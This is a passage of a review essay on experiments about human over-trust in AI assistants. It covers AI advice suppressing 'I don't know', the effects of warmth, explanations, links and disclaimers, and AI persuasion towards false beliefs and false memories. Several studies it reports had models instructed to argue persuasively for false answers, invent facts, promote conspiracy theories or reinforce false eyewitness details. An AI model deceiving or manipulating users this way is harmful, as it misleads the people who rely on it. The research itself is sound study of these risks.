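People who are unsure of an answer can also decline to give one. Shaw and Nave didn't measure this, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) did, in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as what Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and could leave any question unanswered. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get them wrong. In Study 1a, participants could ask the model directly. The later studies used answers the researchers had saved from the model, which participants saw on request or, in Study 4, automatically.

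| Study | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right answers, without AI | Right answers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | no | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310) | no | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812) | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843) | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853) | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
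| 4 | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The steepest fall in "I don't know" answers, from 44% to 3%, was in Study 1b. The headline fall in accuracy, from 27.5% to 9.2%, is the average for groups with no money at stake in Studies 2 to 4. In Study 2, people without AI seldom declined to answer, perhaps because having to rate their confidence after every question encouraged them to guess. Even in that study, access to AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers.

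Only Study 2 measured confidence. With no money at stake, participants without AI were 29.6% confident on average and right 28% of the time, so as a group they had a good idea of how little they knew. Those with AI were 75.9% confident and right 10% of the time. With money at stake, average confidence was nearly twice as high with AI (73.5%) as without it (37.7%).

If the AI had only led people to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know, accuracy would have stayed the same. It fell by about 18 points, so some people must have given a wrong answer to a question they would otherwise have got right. In Study 3, with no money at stake, the share of questions that people answered wrongly rose from about 41% to 88%. Some of the lost right answers were probably lucky guesses, since markers accepted "a car" for Monica's vehicle and green, brown or blue for the turtle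 in *Momo*. One of the saved AI answers called the turtle green, so the AI's answers were sometimes correct under this marking. Someone who copied every AI answer would have scored between about 6% and 11%, depending on how strictly the markers treated a partly right answer about a football kit. In Study 4, participants with no money at stake scored 7%.

When money was at stake, a right answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents and "I don't know" cost nothing, so answering made sense only for someone more than 50% sure. Under these rules, the average participant in Study 3 would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would encourage "I don't know" less when AI was available, but none of the three studies that tested this prediction supported it. In Study 3, for example, money raised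 "I don't know" answers by 9 points without AI and 6 points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Paying people for right answers also made them consult the AI less. In Study 3, they consulted it on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27. People who thought the AI knew more about films than they did should have consulted it more when they were paid for right answers. Participants with AI also became more accurate when money was at stake. In Studies 3 and 4, those without AI did not, so the participants with AI probably weren't just looking the films up. Some of them seem to have had doubts about the AI that they acted on only when money was at stake.

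Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain their results, because the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know this or which model had produced the advice. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the question about Monica's vehicle but were often right on the other five. A person used to assistants like these has decent grounds for being about three-quarters sure of an answer about a football kit, and no particular reason to say "I don't know" after reading it. The experiments show that wrong advice can remove a valuable safeguard, but not that participants should have known better. To test that, the researchers could have told people that the AI had got nine in ten similar questions wrong, then counted how many still gave its answers.

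### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

Jones and colleagues gave some of their participants evidence about the assistant's reliability. In Experiments 1 to 3, undergraduates answered thirty two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half of them right. Each then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which for most was GPT-4.5. The researchers had instructed it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, making things up if necessary. Its falsehoods were therefore deliberate, unlike most of an ordinary assistant's mistakes. The researchers warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

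For the first four questions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. For the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows the share who ended up agreeing with the adviser on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Participant's view beforehand | Correct answers shown? | Adviser had been always right | Half right | Always wrong |
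|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | unsure | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128) | unsure | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (203 in conversations) | sure, and right | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | sure, and right | no | 38% | – | 48% |

Only the people who saw the correct answers relied less on a bad adviser than on a good one. (The gap between 38% and 48% could be chance.) Someone who never learns the correct answers has little evidence about the adviser's record, so keeping her initial opinion of it isn't obviously unreasonable.

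The participant still had some evidence about the adviser, because the first four questions included some she felt very sure about. She should trust an adviser less if it contradicts something she is 90% sure of and fails to persuade her. In Experiment 3, people who didn't see the correct answers accepted 81% of the adviser's true answers but only 48% of its false ones when it disagreed with them on those questions. Rejecting about half of the false answers didn't make them noticeably warier of the adviser on the fifth question.

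The clearest sign of over-trust in these experiments is the 61% in Experiment 1. These participants had just seen the adviser get all four questions wrong. An adviser that was normally right 80% of the time would do that about once in 625 tries, so they had strong evidence that something was wrong with it. If an adviser is always wrong on two-option questions, the option it rejects must be right. When asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life, they gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7. But this group had only 37 people, who had already been unsure of the fifth question. They had also heard the adviser's arguments, and a person can find an argument convincing without trusting whoever makes it. In Experiment 3, another group saw only a one-line statement of the adviser's answer, and just 6% adopted it after seeing four such statements turn out to be wrong.

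The 67% in Experiment 3 comes from the participants who had the best reasons of anyone in that experiment to trust their adviser. The adviser had been right four times out of four, and on two of those questions it had corrected a mistake they had felt sure about. The figure looks worse than the 61% because these participants gave up a true belief they had held with about 95% confidence.

People relied heavily on the adviser from the first conversation, and its mistakes lowered their reliance more clearly than its successes raised it. Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and to trust the adviser more as it proved reliable. Most people have probably used an assistant before, so they already have expectations of a new one. The experiments offered no reward for accuracy. They also took place in a single sitting and recorded beliefs straight after each conversation, so they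 can't show whether the false beliefs lasted.

### Human and AI advisers

Experiment 4 recruited American adults online to compare AI advisers with human ones. Some participants talked to GPT-5 and others to a fellow participant with the same instructions to persuade. Everyone receiving advice saw the correct answers. Over all five conversations, including those in which the adviser defended an answer the participant already held, people ended up with the AI adviser's assigned answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. On the fifth question, where the adviser always disagreed with the participant, the rates work out at about 71% and 48%.

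This result is more likely to reflect the AI's better arguments than a tendency to believe machines because they are machines. Jones and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Of those who had talked to the AI, 94% recognised it as one, but about half of those with a human adviser also thought they had been talking to an AI, and they were no more or less likely to be persuaded than those who thought their adviser was human. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'. The human advisers were not experts, and even when their assigned answer was true, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. It was therefore reasonable for participants to rely somewhat more on the AI, which was better informed.

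The AI may also have been better than human advisers at persuading people of false answers. On the fifth question, the AI persuaded people of true answers 78% of the time and false ones 63% of the time, compared with 65% and 33% for human advisers. The AI's lead was 13 points for true answers and 30 for false ones, though the numbers were too small to rule out chance. Human advisers did worst (26%) when they had to argue for a false answer they had earlier rejected. If people generally find it hard to make a good case for something they think is false, human advisers give listeners some protection that an AI instructed to persuade may not.

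An adviser's past accuracy also influenced participants more when the adviser was an AI. On the fifth question, 90% sided with an AI that had been right every time and 55% with one that had been right half the time, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisers. Each participant had only one adviser, so the experiment doesn't show whom people would believe if an AI and a person disagreed, especially if the person were a doctor or a station clerk.

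### When following the assistant usually pays

Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their figures show why. If people like those in their first study consulted an assistant that was right on 95 of 100 such puzzles, then at the rates calculated above they would gain about 44 right answers and lose one or two. The gain would be smaller on questions they could answer unaided, but on puzzles like these they would be unwise to stop relying on such an assistant.

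There is also evidence that people tend to defer too little. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review of research on advice in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, although averaging the two would have been more accurate. Shaw and Nave cite experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake used it less afterwards. These findings mostly concern numerical estimates and forecasts rather than conversations with an assistant, but they are evidence against any general claim that people believe whatever a machine outputs.

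People in the rigged experiments could also tell, to some extent, when they were likely to be wrong. In Shaw and Nave's Study 3, where participants rated their confidence after each answer, every ten-point rise in confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right. But average confidence was about the same whether the assistant's answer was right or wrong, and it was higher with the assistant than without it. So people may be too sure of the assistant's answers even when they are right to follow them.

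Whether the habit works in ordinary use also depends on how people come to believe that it works. Most users are closer to Jones and colleagues' participants who never saw the correct answers. A user who gets a wrong bus time will find out at the bus stop, but she may never learn that an answer about history was wrong. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time and its user notices one mistake in four. After a hundred answers she will have counted five mistakes, and if she assumes the other 95 answers were right, she will be 95% sure of the next one. Her experience seems to support that confidence only if she forgets that she couldn't check most of the answers.

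## Experiments on what raises and lowers over-trust

An assistant can give the same wrong answer in one flat sentence or in a friendly paragraph with three links. Researchers have varied features like these to find out which make people more trusting and which make them more careful.

A feature that increases acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same amount raises trust overall without helping people tell the two apart. To help them do that, it must widen the gap between the two acceptance rates. A feature that is the same on every answer, such as a cheerful tone or a standing warning, gives no clue about which answers are wrong, so it can widen the gap only by getting people to think or check.

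### Conversation and warmth

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information. The answers varied in how conversational they were, and people found the more conversational ones more credible. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

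Liao and Sundar think conversation weakens the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, incapable of subjective judgement and unable to detect emotions. In an earlier conference abstract about the same experiment, they gave a different explanation, that a chatty assistant feels more like a person who is present. The effect on trust is better established than the reason for it. Under both explanations, people were responding to something that has little to do with whether ginger treats cancer.

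Every answer in that experiment was false, so it can't show whether conversation also makes true answers more credible. *AI talking science* (Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found that it probably does. In the study, 1,059 German adults read accurate information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, either as a chat that unfolded gradually or all at once under headings. The chat format made the source seem more trustworthy and the information more credible, whether the source was a chatbot or a human scientist. The effect can't come only from a change in how people think about machines, since it also occurred with the scientist.

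Warmth also seems to raise trust in right and wrong answers alike. In an experiment in *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was right on about half of them. The warm version opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time). The paper presents this as an effect on over-reliance, but warmth also multiplied the odds of agreeing with a right answer by about 1.9 (p = 0.057). The two p-values fall just either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off, which is a poor reason to think that warmth affects wrong answers more.

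There is less evidence on confident wording. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier findings that confident and humanlike language and presenting the assistant as an expert or a companion all increase trust and reliance. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, although the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

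### Right and wrong advice side by side

Three experiments on other features measured how often people accepted correct and incorrect advice. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An assistant called Theta answered half of the questions correctly, with or without a paragraph of explanation and three links.

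Palod and colleagues had high-school graduates judge answers to hard maths, physics and chemistry problems, with 25 people in each of five groups. Besides the one-sided explanations already described, they tested arguments for and against each answer, the model's full written reasoning, and a summary of that reasoning.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered questions from a law-school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. All the advice included an explanation. One group also saw a disclaimer, another saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and a third got advice that only implied the answer. The figures cover cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

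| Experiment | What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | answer only | 67% | 78% | −11 |
| | explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 |
| | links | 73% | 68% | +5 |
| | explanation and links | 80% | 77% | +3 |
| Palod and colleagues | answer only | 60% | 54% | +6 |
| | explanation in favour | 74% | 58% | +16 |
| | arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | +21 |
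| | summary of reasoning | 66% | 51% | +15 |
| | full reasoning | 75% | 54% | +21 |
| Bo and colleagues | ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | +10 |
| | disclaimer | 71% | 44% | +27 |
| | uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | +14 |
| | answer only implied | 58% | 37% | +21 |

Gaps can be compared only within the same experiment. For example, Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones.

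### Explanations

Explanations make people more likely to accept wrong answers, but in both experiments that compared answers with and without explanations, they raised acceptance of right answers by more. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues' explanations also turned a one-sentence answer into a paragraph, so some of their effect may have come from length.

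Explanations also discourage people from asking follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer with neither explanation nor links, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask. With an explanation, only 28% did, and participants' average confidence in their own answer rose from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7.

In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments for and against an answer judged about 60% of answers correctly, as did people who saw the model's full reasoning, compared with 54% for people who saw only the answer. The two-sided arguments mostly helped people reject wrong answers, while the full reasoning helped them accept right ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments genuinely helped people tell right from wrong. With 25 people per group, even the improvement over seeing only the answer could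 easily be chance. Two-sided arguments are worth testing on a larger sample, particularly where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

People were also poor judges of whether the reasoning had helped them. When they rated the full reasoning as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

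### Stated uncertainty

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI search to questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. People trusted the answers less when highlighting marked the AI's confidence. One version marked uncertain passages in orange, and the other also marked confident ones in green. Because nobody saw green alone, the design doesn't quite support Li and Aral's conclusion that highlighting lowered trust whether the confidence was high or low. People may have been reacting to the orange.

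Bo and colleagues' experiment highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 18 percentage points and of right advice by 14, though the drop for right advice could be due to chance. The highlighting was a noisy guide to which advice to reject, because a word can be improbable when the model has the facts right but could have phrased the sentence differently.

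People also disagree about what an AI's confidence means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer and she wouldn't need to, so an indicator meant to guide her checking would replace it.

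Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people an answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, either with one of several confidence or source indicators or without any. The indicators had small effects on trust and perceived accuracy, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. This doesn't count against the indicators, because people no longer need them once they know the result. People were sceptical of the medical answers regardless of the indicator.

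Steyvers and colleagues had more success by rewording explanations to match the model's confidence in each answer. This narrowed both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. Uncertain wording is useful when it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong, since the same hedge on every answer would only make people more doubtful.

### Disclaimers

In another experiment, Greussing and colleagues told some of 508 German adults that a chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The warning had no detectable effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. More than half of the participants answered a question about the warning incorrectly, but excluding them didn't change the result. The chatbot's information was accurate, so an effective warning would have made people doubt true information.

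Bo and colleagues tested three interventions. Only one, a disclaimer reminding people to verify the AI's advice and adapt it to their problem, reduced acceptance of wrong advice without reducing acceptance of right advice. With the disclaimer, the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04), and people took little extra time.

However, this was one of twelve such comparisons, covering three interventions on the law questions and three ways of scoring a separate estimation task. With that many, at least one result this strong would often turn up by chance. The disclaimer had no clear effect on the ratio in the estimation task, and people's final scores on the law questions didn't differ detectably between groups. Bo and colleagues also warn that users may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see on every answer.

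### Links and contradictions

Links to sources have the best evidence for helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding links to a bare answer raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The difference between these effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002) in a preregistered analysis. With links, people took about 11 seconds longer per question when the answer was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong, perhaps because they were trying to resolve a conflict between the answer and the source.

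Even so, people with links still accepted 68% of the wrong answers. They opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Some of that difference may exist because the people who chose to click differed from those who didn't.

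These links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Li and Aral also tested invalid references and found that they raised trust as much as valid ones. A link can therefore help people who open it while making everyone else more trusting for no good reason. A publisher who wants links to reduce over-trust has to make sure that the links work and that people read them.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface meant to make sources easier to use. It split an AI's answer into separate claims and matched each to evidence in research papers. Twenty-six NASA researchers edited AI-written drafts with this interface and with ordinary citations. The new interface lowered average trust in the AI from 4.2 to 3.7 out of 7, but people kept about as much of the AI's text (75% against 73%) and found the interface harder to use. Many blamed the time limit of about twenty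 minutes. The measure of reliance counted changed words, so it can't show whether people corrected the passages that needed it.

Contradictions are a more direct clue that something is wrong. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included both the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the self-contradictory answers and 83% of the other wrong answers with explanations. The contradictions arose naturally on three particular questions, so the questions may explain part of the difference. Designers wouldn't add contradictions on purpose, and a model that contradicts itself less often will give readers fewer such clues to its remaining mistakes.

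### Checking and answering first

Liao and Sundar also tested ways to prompt people to check answers. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a verification button before continuing, and some could click it if they wished. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, which nearly half of those with a choice did. But the test included only false answers, so it doesn't show whether the button helped people tell true answers from false ones or just made them trust all answers less.

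Asking the assistant follow-up questions may not help much. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then asked it follow-up questions. Only 3 of 47 answers changed, all from wrong to right, but people became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in 8.

In *The Decision to Verify*, participants who consulted more AI sources were somewhat more accurate overall, while those who opened more ordinary web pages were not. This doesn't show that a second chatbot is generally a better check than a web page, because participants chose what to consult and the researchers built most of the questions around confusing or conflicting sources, which may have made ordinary search unusually unhelpful.

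Answering before seeing the advice should help in principle, because people can then see whether the assistant disagrees with them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites work in which "cognitive forcing functions", interface features designed to make users think, reduced over-reliance. But it also matters how such features affect people's acceptance of correct advice. Bo and colleagues had every participant answer first, so their experiment can't show what difference answering first made. Participants still switched to wrong advice 56% of the time when it came without any intervention.

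In Bo and colleagues' estimation task, people guessed quantities such as the number of jellybeans in a picture. When the advice gave the steps but left people to work out the final number, the share who moved towards bad advice at all fell from 85% to 57%. But the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%, and the time people spent on the advice, relative to their first attempt, nearly doubled.

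### Who is more trusting

People's existing attitudes often matter more than the design of an answer. In Greussing and colleagues' warning experiment, the effect size for attitudes towards chatbots was 0.55, compared with 0.07 for the warning (Cohen's *f*, where 0.4 is conventionally large). Li and Aral found higher trust in AI search among graduates, people with experience in technology industries, Republicans and frequent users of AI. Links raised trust more among people with less education.

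None of this shows that these groups over-trust AI. Frequent users may trust it more because they have seen it give good answers. Bo and colleagues found that frequent users rated the advice more favourably, but that frequency of use didn't predict whether people followed it.

In *The Decision to Verify*, participants with higher trust in chatbots agreed more often with both right and wrong answers, and they were less likely to open other websites. People who considered a question easy for a chatbot were also more likely to agree with its answer, whether or not it was right. People who felt they knew the subject were more likely to accept a wrong answer about it.

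Knowledge of chatbots was more useful. People who rated their own chatbot literacy one standard deviation higher had about 50% higher odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong, and did not do detectably worse when it was right. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that teaching people about chatbots would have the same effect.

### When more doubt makes people worse off

Suppose an assistant and its users disagree on 100 questions, and highlighting changes acceptance as it did in Bo and colleagues' law test. If the assistant is right on 50 of them, highlighting leads users to reject 7 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones. If it is right on 90, they reject about 13 more right answers and about 2 more wrong ones. Highlighting does more harm than good once the assistant is right on more than about 56% of disagreements. That threshold is lower still if some users who reject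 a wrong answer keep a different wrong answer of their own.

Links would avoid this trade-off if Kim and colleagues' results hold elsewhere, because links in their study raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. They would improve accuracy whether the assistant was usually right or usually wrong, though the benefit might not always be worth the extra time.

Reducing trust in general is even riskier because some people start out doubtful. Li and Aral found that people trusted identical information less when a label attributed it to AI rather than traditional search. If the information is good and a reader has no reason to doubt it, making her more suspicious adds to her under-trust.

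## Experiments on false beliefs and passing them on

A false claim from an AI assistant can outlast the conversation if the user believes it, remembers it, puts it into their own work and passes it on. Researchers have run experiments on each of these steps, but they usually test one step at a time and have studied belief far more than passing claims on. They have also tested conversations in which the assistant corrects false beliefs, where a user who distrusts it misses the benefit of the correction.

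### Believing a false claim

The early experiments used models that are now long out of date. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. It correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines, but of the 20 true ones it labeled 4 false and was unsure about 13. When it labeled a true headline false, the share of people who believed the headline fell by about 13 percentage points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points. Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones. Human fact-checks did, probably because they gave a clear verdict on the true headlines.

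These reactions weren't obviously over-trust. ChatGPT was right about 18 of the 22 headlines it called false, so people who then believed them less were responding to decent evidence. Of the 15 headlines it was unsure about, 13 were true, so in this set its uncertainty was a sign that a headline was true, though participants had little way of knowing that.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, asked 1,192 people to rate headlines or trivia from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their rating. Wrong verdicts were more persuasive with a reason written by GPT-3 than without one. Reasons for wrong verdicts also persuaded people more than reasons for right ones, though this effect was weaker when the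 conclusion didn't follow from the reason.

Wrong verdicts may have had an advantage because they had more room to change people's ratings. Someone who correctly gives a true statement a 4 can move up by only one point but down by three. The study also seems to have mislabeled at least one statement. Danry and colleagues list "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and their deceptive explanation is that the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are orange, so anyone convinced by that explanation ended up with a correct belief.

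More recent experiments use newer models and whole conversations. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check rated 91% of these theories false. Each participant then talked to a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. In all but one study, the instructions allowed the model to make things up. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100, and how many of the model's factual claims the fact-check rated false when the model was instructed to argue for the theory.

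| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it | False claims when told to argue for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 3.6% |

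Most of the models that were free to lie could raise belief about as well as they could lower it. Jones and colleagues' adviser also persuaded many people of falsehoods. Arguing for the truth was somewhat more likely to change belief by a large amount. In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But participants in that study rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information.

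### Conversations that correct beliefs

People who already believe a conspiracy theory can also change their minds. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 such people, in which an AI argued against a theory each person named. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points on average, compared with 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about something else. Of those who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23% ended up leaning against it, compared with 1.5% of the other group.

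The first experiment removed features of the conversation one at a time to find out which of them mattered.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
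| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Each comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 6 or 7 points or more, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences. A single written message had most of the effect of a full conversation, reducing belief by 11.8 points in the second experiment. Conversation probably helps somewhat, since *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that GPT-4o changed political opinions 41% more in conversation than with a fixed message. That research involved nearly 77,000 people in the UK, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025).

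Trust in AI made a difference, but not a large one. *Just the Facts* combined three experiments and found that people whose trust in AI was well below average still lowered their belief in their theory by about 11 points more than a comparison group. They weren't simply deferring to the AI's verdict that the theory was false, but they did have to rely on it for many of the facts it cited, because few people can check a claim about steel beams or vaccine trials during a conversation.

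### Why the same method works in both directions

An AI assistant persuades people largely by giving them many specific claims that address their own reasons for what they believe. People can usually tell whether a claim is relevant but often can't tell whether it is true, so an invented statistic can persuade them as a real one would. Whether they end up with better beliefs depends on which side the assistant takes and how freely it can lie.

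Developers have considerable control over both. When GPT-5.2 was told to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6%. Telling GPT-4o to use only true claims made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, with little effect on how well it debunked them. In some conversations, it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend.

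An assistant can mislead people with true statements. For example, it could correctly say that the American flag on the moon seems to ripple in photographs, but leave out that a horizontal rod held it up. In the two studies where Costello and colleagues allowed GPT-4o to lie, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which it promoted a theory raised belief by about 11 points. A user could have perfectly calibrated confidence in each claim and still reach a false conclusion because the assistant chose which facts to mention. This user trusts the assistant too much by assuming that it has presented the evidence fairly.

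People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whether they were being misled or corrected. Frequent users of AI changed their beliefs less.

### Assistants and web search

Most people who ask an assistant about politics are using one that hasn't been instructed to deceive them. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people in the UK research issues such as immigration and climate change with either an assistant or a search engine. Both groups came to agree more with true statements and less with false ones, by almost the same amount. The assistant group took about 18 minutes and the search group about 20.

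In a separate trial with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support users' existing views made no detectable difference to what they learned. This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, but the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so it may have moved some people towards the truth and others away from it, leaving the average unchanged.

Other comparisons with search found similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned Americans to ChatGPT, Google or no help while they answered questions about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned about as much as Google users and were about as confident in what they had learned, but they understood the material somewhat better. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that could draw on the official voter guide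 and gave others an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. Because this chatbot could draw on an official document, the result may not carry over to a general assistant.

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), however, reports seven experiments with 10,462 people in which participants developed shallower knowledge from an AI's summary than from web links, even when the core facts were the same. The paper attributes this to searchers having to find and combine sources themselves. Political quizzes might miss the difference, since someone can know that a statement is true without being able to do much with it.

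Access to AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI access raised undergraduates' scores on a new topic by 0.25 standard deviations compared with no AI, and that the gain was still there a week later.

These gains don't show that people noticed the assistant's mistakes, only that it was right often enough to help.

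### Remembering it

Many experiments measure belief within minutes of the conversation, but in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) also tested people a week later. Two hundred people watched a silent video of an armed robbery. All except a control group then answered 25 questions about it, five of them misleading. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

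Some participants answered questions on a form, and others answered a chatbot that only read out the questions. A third group talked to a generative chatbot instructed to agree with and reinforce their answers. If someone said there had been a camera by the car, the chatbot confirmed this, added details and praised their attention. The table shows the average number of the five false details that people in each group later remembered as real.

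| Group | Straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The false memories from the generative chatbot lasted, but the gap between the chatbot and control groups shrank from about 26 points to 16 because the control group's memories got worse. The misleading questions had a considerable effect even when asked on paper. The study had no human interviewer who praised wrong answers, so it can't show whether a chatbot distorts memory more than a person would.

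A false memory is different from over-trust, because a witness can absorb a detail from a question without deciding whether to trust its source. But a false memory may be harder to correct, because someone who thinks she saw the car has no reason to wonder whether the chatbot was reliable.

Questioning by a chatbot can also protect memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, people who first gave an account to a chatbot recalled more accurately and made up fewer details in a later interview than a control group did. They did about as well as people who gave their first account in person. An early interview seems to help memory when it collects what the witness saw and to harm it when it introduces things the witness didn't see.

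### Putting it into one's own work

The 2026 laboratory study *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* traced false claims into what people wrote. Its 77 participants used a GPT-4 assistant, could also use a search engine, and had about 15 minutes for each task.

In one task, participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert. The assistant defended a plausible but wrong ranking, for example by arguing that matches are crucial on the moon because oxygen is limited. In another task, participants summarised a 700-word scientific article, and the assistant's summary contained 11 altered facts. In the third, they planned a trip to Copenhagen using the assistant's advice, which contained 20 errors, such as wrong admission prices and places that weren't in the city. The assistant had instructions to stand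 by its errors in the summary and to justify those in the travel advice.

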